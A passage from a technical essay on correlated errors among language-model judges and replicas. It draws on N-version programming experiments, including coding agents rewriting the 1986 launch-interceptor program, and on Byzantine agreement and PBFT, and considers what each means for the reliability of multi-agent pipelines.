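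Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same trend using a different measure, partly on the same leaderboard. Both studies date from 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in models from late 2026.

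### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how much independent information a panel of nine model judges provides. The judges came from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

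The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. The first five already provide 1.96 on average. At this correlation (ρ = 0.391), a panel of any size would have fewer than 1/ρ, or about 2.6, effective votes.

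| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the main test, MNLI, Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy. The actual panel reached 72%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy added only 0.2 points.

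All nine judge models gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items. That label was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29. On another 22 items, all nine models were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item.

Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of items where the judges disagreed. But a stage that halted on every disagreement would have stopped 68% of the items and still got one in eleven of the rest wrong.

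Some of these errors are debatable because people disagree on many of the items. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Rewording the prompt and making the answers more random changed almost nothing. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the main figure to 1.94, perhaps because they reasoned in similar ways. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

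Effective votes are a poor guide to accuracy when models can give different wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that in open-ended problems, wrong reasoning can lead to many different results while correct reasoning leads to one. The right answer can then win with less than half the votes, even if the models tend to fail on the same problems.

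### Questions that every model gets wrong

With more than two models, the all-wrong rate (β) also matters. This is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. (It is not the β that Xie and colleagues use for the spread of a false claim.) Chen points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) that a system that selects one of its models' answers, by a vote or any other rule, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions.

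Pairwise correlations don't determine β in a pool of three or more models. For example, suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. The table lists the models that get each question wrong in each of two pools.

| Question | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model gets two of the four questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one. Every model's error rate is therefore 50%, and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. The pools still differ in β, which is 0 in Pool 1 and 25% in Pool 2. Although Pool 1 has the lower β, a majority vote fails on three questions there, compared with one in Pool 2.

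In June 2026 Chen measured β for a collection of models that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on the mathematics tests, 52 on the multiple-choice science test and 18 on the programming test.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
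| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Science (GPQA), multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% | up to 3% |
| Science (GPQA), free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

Chen then checked how well pairwise correlations predicted the 5.2% rate on MATH-500. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all 67 language models predicted 2.3%. A simpler version was accurate for pairs of models but predicted only about 40% of the actual rate for the full pool.

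The likely reason is that some questions defeat every model at once. If a share π of the questions does this, and each of m models errs independently with probability α on the rest, then:

β = π + (1 − π) · αᵐ

As the pool grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and β approaches π. The example with ten thousand documents and half of the errors shared has the same structure, with π at 1% for each stage.

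These rates rest on few questions, and β includes cases where the models gave different wrong answers, which a stage that compares answers would notice. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) counted only unanimous wrong answers. Its four models, all from different families, gave none in 530 mathematics problems and six in 198 GPQA questions. The model pools and problems differ from Chen's, but unanimous errors are the ones that matter for compare and halt, and in mathematics they seem to be much rarer than β suggests.

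The two GPQA results in Chen's table come from the same set of questions. The number of questions that every model got wrong rose from zero with multiple choice to ten out of 79 when Chen removed the options and asked for free responses. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

A rate near zero on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that the models have different knowledge. If 52 models all guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million. Guessing correctly is much harder in free responses, which are closer to what a pipeline stage produces when it extracts a figure or drafts a text. But the 12.7% figure depends on grades from five language models, which may share errors of their own.

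### Mixing model families

Developers often choose replicas from different companies, hoping that their errors will differ. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether they do by having 15 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families judge claims from five datasets. The researchers mostly read each model's judgement with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

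The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement differed less, at 9.8% of the false claims for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another kind of probe, different-family pairs again had a lower correlation than same-family pairs (0.35 versus 0.42), but their false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

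The gain was so small because chance overlap (p₁·p₂) contributed about 5 points of false agreement whether or not the two models were related, and correlation fell only from 4.9 points within families to 3.8 across them. These figures cover the families with more than one model in the study. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an owner learns far more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

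However, the result depends on high error rates, since these probes wrongly accepted around a fifth of the false claims. In the ten-thousand-document example, each replica errs on only 2% of documents at a stage. Two replicas would both err by chance on only 0.04% of documents, so nearly all the shared errors come from correlation. If two wrong replicas always give the same answer, comparing their answers leaves about 349 silent errors at a correlation of 0.36 and about 256 at 0.26, a reduction of more than a quarter. A correlation measured on difficult claims may not hold when errors are this rare, but a pipeline with low error rates probably has more to gain from mixing families than one would expect from the 9.8% and 8.9%.

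In other studies, mixed pools helped when the models were equally good. Chen compared three answers from one model with single answers from three different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers and 0.42 between different models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average and scored higher in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

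Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to choose a diverse pool of models without an answer key. They collected responses to open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran them through a file-compression program. If two responses shrink more together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. The researchers subtracted what response length and character frequency would explain, and used the rest to measure how differently two models write.

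By majority vote, the most diverse groups of five gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, and slightly more right answers. When four of the five had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered. This kind of diversity therefore helped majority voting, but under the four-of-five rule, which is close to compare and halt, it mainly produced more halts.

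A vote among models of unequal quality is usually less accurate than its best member alone. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026, not the Kim who wrote the leaderboard study) tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the best member in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that require combining several documents. Yet in every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong.

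The error rate of a three-way majority vote is 3D − 2F, where D is the rate at which two members are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the rate at which all three are wrong. In the invented example, D is 25% in both pools, but F is 0 in one and 25% in the other, so the votes are wrong 75% and 25% of the time, respectively. A vote is worthwhile only if its error rate is lower than that of its best member. Some common measures of diversity don't help much in finding such trios. One had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so an owner who maximised it would mostly be choosing weaker models.

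### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues calculate a minimum without that knowledge by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two models that both accept both claims must have made the same error. The share of pairs where this happens is the minimum for false agreement.

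Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, and the test detects the contradiction. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and no program can distinguish them from correct answers by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip.

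With the Boeing figure, a program could ask two replicas whether the cost of goods sold was above $70 billion, and then whether it was $70 billion or less. A replica that answered yes to both would be contradicting itself, and the program could detect that. But if both replicas had read $71.2 billion, they would answer yes and then no, and the test would find no contradiction.

In the experiments, the test caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a general tendency to answer yes, and correcting for it lowered the share to 30% to 78%. On the three harder datasets, the test caught only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors, because the probes had been trained on both claims of each pair and seldom contradicted themselves. The test is therefore less useful for more consistent models, and its result is a lower limit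 that could be far below the true rate.

The test also needs the claims in each pair to contradict each other. If a program generates the opposite claims and some pairs contain two true claims, the models can accept both without error, and the minimum no longer holds.

To find the remaining errors, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes had accepted and ranked them by the lower of the two confidence scores. In the tenth with the lowest scores, 23% of the claims were false, compared with about 10% overall. The more accurate probe ranked the claims slightly better on its own than the two did together. An owner with money for one more reviewer may therefore do better with a stronger model than with another equally strong one.

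### Why models share mistakes

Some apparent errors are faults in the question or the answer key. The Colombian law study looked for the likely reasons that models failed its ten hardest questions, each of which at most one of 15 models got right. Two referred to a document that the models hadn't received. One depended on a recent court ruling, one was ambiguous, one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute, and one had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)". Two others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models tended to choose more concrete options.

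*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found similar problems in other tests, including duplicate options and wrong answers copied from older benchmarks. A unanimous answer that contradicts the key may therefore be right. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the models unanimously contradicted the key on 134 of 1,500 questions, which the researchers treat as possible errors in the key. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) is more cautious, since models can also share a gap in their knowledge. Its researchers checked three suspicious questions by hand and found that one had independent evidence of a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

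Errors in the answer key could also partly explain why shared errors rise with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 questions in a test of 1,000. A model that scores 60% has 400 answers marked wrong, and at most 7.5% of those can be due to the key. For a model that scores 90%, the figure is up to 30%. Two good models would give the same right answer to those questions, and both would be marked wrong. As far as their descriptions show, neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues removed such questions from their main results.

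Wrong answer keys can't fully explain the correlated errors, though. Gorbett and colleagues found error correlations of 0.28 for text answers and 0.36 for probes on a curated set of simple factual statements with almost no wrong labels. On their noisiest dataset, the correlations were lower, at 0.24 and 0.19.

Difficulty could also explain shared mistakes, since all models are more likely to fail on a hard question. Kohli compared the judges with simulated independent ones that found the same items difficult. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI when measured coarsely, and between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset, when measured more finely. Goel and colleagues likewise found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and language models may find different items difficult.

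The remaining explanation is that developers build models in similar ways from overlapping data, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Tieman and Markou suggest this is why they found so little diversity across 20 providers. It also fits the effects of company and architecture that Kim and colleagues measured, and Goel and colleagues' finding that similarity rises faster in models trained to follow instructions. All of this evidence is indirect. Testing the explanation properly would mean training otherwise equal models on different data, which none of these studies did.

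Mistakes that come from a shared convention are easier to fix than those that come from shared training data. In *LLMs as a Jury*, two of the six unanimous errors on GPQA were grading mistakes. In one of the others, all four models correctly calculated a reaction's energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram. Replicas that read company filings could easily make the same kind of error with thousands and millions, or with calendar and financial years. An owner can prevent many such errors by stating the unit and the period in the task, which costs much less than running another replica.

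Replicas in a pipeline also share any error in their common input, and these benchmarks don't include such errors. For the replicas' errors to be more independent, each replica would have to fetch its own copy of the source, preferably by a different route.

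## Independently written programs that fail together

Engineers faced shared errors long before language models existed. Three copies of a program on three computers protect against a broken processor, but every copy contains the same programming mistakes. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

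The reliability argument for independently written programs is the same as for voting replicas. If each version fails independently on one input in a thousand, a majority vote among three fails on only about three in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems that relied on this idea. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Both systems used compare and halt, so neither could detect a mistake that its two programs shared.

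### A million tests of 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether such shared mistakes are as rare as the argument assumes. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

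Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Every shared fault appeared at both universities, so distance between the students made no difference. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed every time the second did.

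Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of about 700 per million inputs for single programs and 40 per million for votes among three. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on about one input per million on average.

The criticisms came mainly from Avižienis and his former students, who argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a later NASA experiment had used a process close to the critics' own. Its 20 programs didn't fail independently either, although voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

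Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever two of the three programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise any program could become perfectly reliable by always aborting. The distinction still matters for a pipeline that should fail loudly, because differing wrong answers leave it without an answer, while matching ones produce a silent error. The figure of 1,255 includes both cases.

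### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors work in complete isolation. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs by separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the result for an input chosen at random:

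P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability of them failing together would be the squared average. The variance is the excess over that probability. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

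In the ten-thousand-document example, suppose that all extraction errors fall on the same 400 hard documents, and that any program has a 50% chance of failing on each of these. Two programs then each fail on about 200 documents, which is the assumed 2%, and fail together on about 100. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only about four. When one program fails on a document, that document must be hard, so the chance that the other fails too is 50% instead of 2%.

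A majority vote among three programs would not help here, because on each hard document at least two of the three fail half the time, exactly as often as a single program does.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, so what is hard for one team may be easy for another. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions, which unlike a variance can be negative, replaces the variance in the formula.

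Suppose one method has trouble with 400 scanned documents and the other with 400 documents that contain nested tables, and no document is in both groups. The two programs would never fail together, which is better than the four joint failures that independence predicts.

Programs written by different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but this is hard to count on. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation between the methods' difficulty functions was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in another, rather contrived case. They also warn that a different method doesn't help if it is much worse, because its programs may fail on the other method's hard inputs as well as on their own. Different methods aren't always better for two-out-of-three voting either. In some constructed cases, the vote is less reliable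 with three equally reliable methods than with one method used three times.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment using agents that write and correct programs by themselves. It used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination wrote one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal from the 1986 specification.

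Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 failed loudly, since 12 didn't produce the required program and five crashed immediately. The 48 programs that passed then ran on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
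| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but votes among three of the agents' programs failed about three times as often as votes among three of the students'. The students had made many different mistakes, which a vote can correct, while the agents mostly made the same one. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

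Almost all of these failures probably come from two conditions that ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

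The mistake occurred in all three languages and with several agents. In each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 24 for Python, five for Rust and three for Pascal. The acceptance tests were also unlikely to catch the mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

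### What the average hides

Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with coding agents a useful strategy, mainly because voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The majority was never wrong in 68% of these groups, while 56% of single programs never failed.

However, one program accounts for 56% of all the failures. It failed on 10,469 inputs, including the shared 419. On the other 10,050 it failed alone, so any two of the others could outvote it. Without that program, the average would be about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a vote among three, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

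The bad program also makes the joint failures look less surprising than they are. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 115, and about 85 of those would involve the bad program because it failed so often. Without it, the expected number falls to about 30, but the observed number is still 429.

Voting helped much less against the common mistake. About 37% of the single programs failed on the shared 419 inputs, and so did about 31% of the votes among three, because two programs with the mistake outvote a correct one. The groups that failed this way were the worst, with 419 failures each, and any of the 27 single programs that never failed would have done better. Larger groups would help slowly, since programs with the mistake would still outvote the correct ones in about 27% of votes among five.

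Compare and halt does better against this kind of mistake. If all three programs had to agree, the 419 errors would stay silent only in the groups where all three contained the mistake, about 5% of groups. The other groups containing the mistake would halt on those inputs. This assumes that programs with the mistake give the same wrong output, as they probably would for a yes-or-no condition.

The owner could also pick one of the 27 perfect programs, but the acceptance tests can't identify them, because all 48 programs passed. Choosing by agent would have worked better, since all 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests then completed the million inputs without a failure. But the experiment used only one specification and one program per combination, so this result is weak evidence about which agent would do best on another task.

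### Twelve models and 224 problems

A month later, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) published a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust for 224 programming-contest problems. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several small open models, but no top model of the time. The researchers also varied the prompt, using a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, or a request for an unconventional solution.

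Their measure of independence compares two programs that each fail at least one test. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, independence predicts that they share E = F₁F₂/T failures. With O for the number they actually share, the score is:

Z = (O − E) / √[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))]

Suppose two programs each fail two of ten tests. If their failures were independent, they would share 0.4 failures on average. If they fail the same two tests, the numerator is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the denominator is about 0.53, so Z is 3. A Z of zero means the programs share as many failures as expected by chance.

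The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that programs fail together more on hard inputs, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model. But the two scores aren't directly comparable. The score, Z, is the ordinary correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. There were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, so the score would have risen even if the correlation had stayed the same. The scores also leave out programs that passed every test, so they can't be compared with the correlations between models on question sets.

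The effect on voting is easier to interpret. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. (These figures seem to exclude the edge cases, since only about two thirds of the programs that passed an initial screening were right on every test.) The researchers also calculated how much of the improvement available from independent failures each kind of group achieved. For votes among five, the shares were:

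| What the programs had in common or varied | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and changing the prompt barely mattered, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Which models were combined also made a large difference. Votes that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the available improvement. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its best combination, with GPT-4.1-mini.

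The small benefit from changing language seems to conflict with the results of Ron and colleagues, whose agents made the same mistake in all three languages. The results probably differ because the mistakes were of different kinds. The contest programs sometimes failed because a number grew too large for its storage, which happens in C but not with Python's ordinary integers. The agents computed the wrong circle, a geometry error that a programmer can make in any language.

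Using different programming languages may vary loud failures more than silent ones. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 programs, written by seven models, that didn't compile or crashed when run, and found that the types of error varied strongly between languages and models. A pipeline already detects those errors, but using another language may not prevent the silent ones.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall properties of a grid, such as its size, where the task required reasoning about how the values were arranged.

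Differences in code are an equally poor guide to whether programs will fail together. On a scale where 1 means identical, C++ programs had an average similarity of 0.76 when the same model wrote them and 0.55 when different models did. Yet programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. As with replicas that answer questions, the only way to find the overlap is to run the programs on the same tests.

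### When the specification is ambiguous

All of these forms of diversity begin after someone has written the specification. If the specification has two possible meanings and every program adopts the wrong one, the programs agree, and neither a vote nor a comparison detects the error. If the programs adopt different meanings, a vote passes on the more common one and hides the ambiguity, while compare and halt brings the disagreement to someone's attention.

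Suppose an extraction stage has to find each company's debt, and the instructions don't say whether to include leases. Programs written by five models in five languages could all omit leases. We can't tell from the contest problems how often this happens, because Nogueira and colleagues chose them for their precise specifications and regard them as a best case for independence. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) notes that most tests of code generation also assume that each task has one intended meaning.

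The two launch interceptor experiments led to different conclusions about how much the specification was to blame. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from it, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their main example doesn't support this. Whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, so the agents' circumcircle mistake was an error in hard geometry.

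They did find one real ambiguity, in the specification's conditions about angles. A program could measure the interior angle between three points, which is at most 180 degrees, or the angle on the other side, which can be larger. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers makes them differ in borderline cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs used a different method from the reference program, so they were counted as wrong. According to the published figures, this can explain at most about ten of the 429 joint failures.

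An older remedy is to write the specification more than once. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues took two specifications of the same system, written independently in a formal language, and checked them against each other before any programming began. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, so only the wording was independent. For a pipeline, two people could each write the instructions for a stage and compare them before giving either version to an agent.

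## Byzantine agreement among agents

Comparing and voting both rely on a program that collects the replicas' answers and applies one rule to them. Some groups of agents have no such program. For instance, agents from different companies may have to agree on a delivery date by exchanging messages, and a faulty agent could tell one partner March and another May. Byzantine agreement protocols let the non-faulty members of such a group reach the same decision whatever the faulty ones send.

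### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a commander who sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Any of these generals may be a traitor, including the commander. They communicate only by messenger, and a solution must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Validity: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

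Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. If their messages are unsigned, no method can guarantee both that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they follow the commander's order when the commander is loyal. For example, Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying.

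If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander ordered an attack, so validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. If the commander is the traitor, the two lieutenants received different orders and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat. When the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks and the other retreats, which violates agreement. More messages don't help, because the traitor can keep repeating the same lie.

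A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three orders received. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have two true copies and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they make the same choice. (They retreat if there is no majority.)

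In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could tolerate one traitor by each playing the parts of about a third of that group, and three generals can't do that. The bound is the same if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, so agents that exchange figures can't avoid it by accepting figures that are close instead of equal.

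### Signatures and the cost of a practical protocol

The traitor in the three-general case succeeds by misreporting what someone else said. Unforgeable signatures prevent this. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders, which prove that the commander is a traitor, and then both follow a fixed rule, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues show that with signatures, loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors, though the problem is only meaningful with at least two loyal generals. The lieutenants also need a known limit on how long a message can take, or they can't tell when they have received every order.

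The internet has no limit on how late a message can arrive. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed PBFT, a protocol that keeps its replicas consistent however long messages take. Even with signatures, it needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. With n replicas, the protocol can't wait for more than n − f responses, because the f faulty replicas may never respond. But the f missing replicas may be correct and just slow, in which case f of the responses come from faulty ones. The correct responses still have to outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be at least 3f + 1.

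PBFT handles a request in five steps:

1. The client sends the request to one replica, the primary, which numbers it and forwards it to the others.
2. Each of the others tells all the replicas which request it received under that number.
3. A replica that has 2f matching messages from step 2 announces that it is ready to commit.
4. After 2f + 1 such announcements, including its own, a replica carries out the request and sends the client the result.
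5. The client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have sent it, since at least one of them must be correct.

If the primary stalls, the other replicas time out and replace it. Not counting the client's messages, the protocol sends 2n(n − 1) messages per request, which grows much more slowly than the cost of the generals' method without signatures:

| Faults tolerated | Replicas | Messages, generals' method | Messages, PBFT |
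|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 | 84 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 | 180 |

Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system on PBFT that took 3% longer than a standard one on a benchmark. PBFT's messages are short and ordinary code sends them, so in a pipeline the extra model calls would probably add far more overhead than the messages.

### Agreement on a wrong value

A protocol can satisfy both agreement and validity even when the order is a bad one. If a loyal commander misjudges the enemy's strength, every loyal lieutenant still carries out the mistaken order. Lamport and colleagues note that, similarly, a faulty input device may supply meaningless values to a computer system, and a solution guarantees only that all the processors use the same value.

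Suppose four replicas of an extraction agent run PBFT, and all of them misread Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion. The primary forwards the request, the replicas confirm that they received the same request, and each announces that it is ready. They then execute the request and send four identical replies to the next stage, which needed only two. Every round succeeds and every signature is valid, but the figure is wrong. The protocol tolerates only one faulty replica out of four, and none of its steps can detect that all four are faulty.

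Castro and Liskov acknowledge that PBFT can't mask a software error that occurs at all replicas. They assume that replicas fail independently and suggest N-version programming as one way to achieve this. But independently written programs often fail together, as do different language models.

Two replicas that make the same mistake can cause the client to accept a wrong answer, because it accepts the first two matching replies. If all wrong answers are identical, the first three replies always contain a matching pair, so the result is the same as a majority vote among three, assuming wrong replies don't arrive sooner than right ones. In the ten-thousand-document example, each replica errs on an assumed 2% of documents per stage. PBFT with four replicas at every stage would then leave about 59 silent errors if the replicas err independently and about 505 if they share half their errors, the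 same as with the three-way vote. The fourth replica protects against agents that fall silent or contradict themselves, but not against wrong answers.

Agreement does help ensure that correct replicas work from the same input, a more basic requirement of voting. Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a clock as it advances and get different times, though nothing is broken. Replicas that fetch a web page during an update could disagree for the same reason.

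Replicas can each fetch their own copy of a source, so that one bad download can't mislead them all, and still work from the same input if they share every copy before calculating and then all use the full set. Lamport and colleagues recommend much the same for missile defence, with several radars that all send their readings to every processor.

### When a pipeline needs a protocol

Most pipelines have one owner, whose code starts the agents and collects their outputs. If the owner trusts that code, the agents don't need to reach agreement among themselves.

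With f + 1 replicas and at most f wrong answers, at least one answer is right, so any error shows up as a disagreement and the program can halt. With 2f + 1 replicas, the right answers are in the majority and the program can pass them on. (Patel and colleagues also use 2f + 1, but they justify it by treating wrong answers as crash faults, when they are value faults.)

| Who collects the answers | What the group can do | Replicas for f faults | Replicas for one fault |
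|---|---|---|---|
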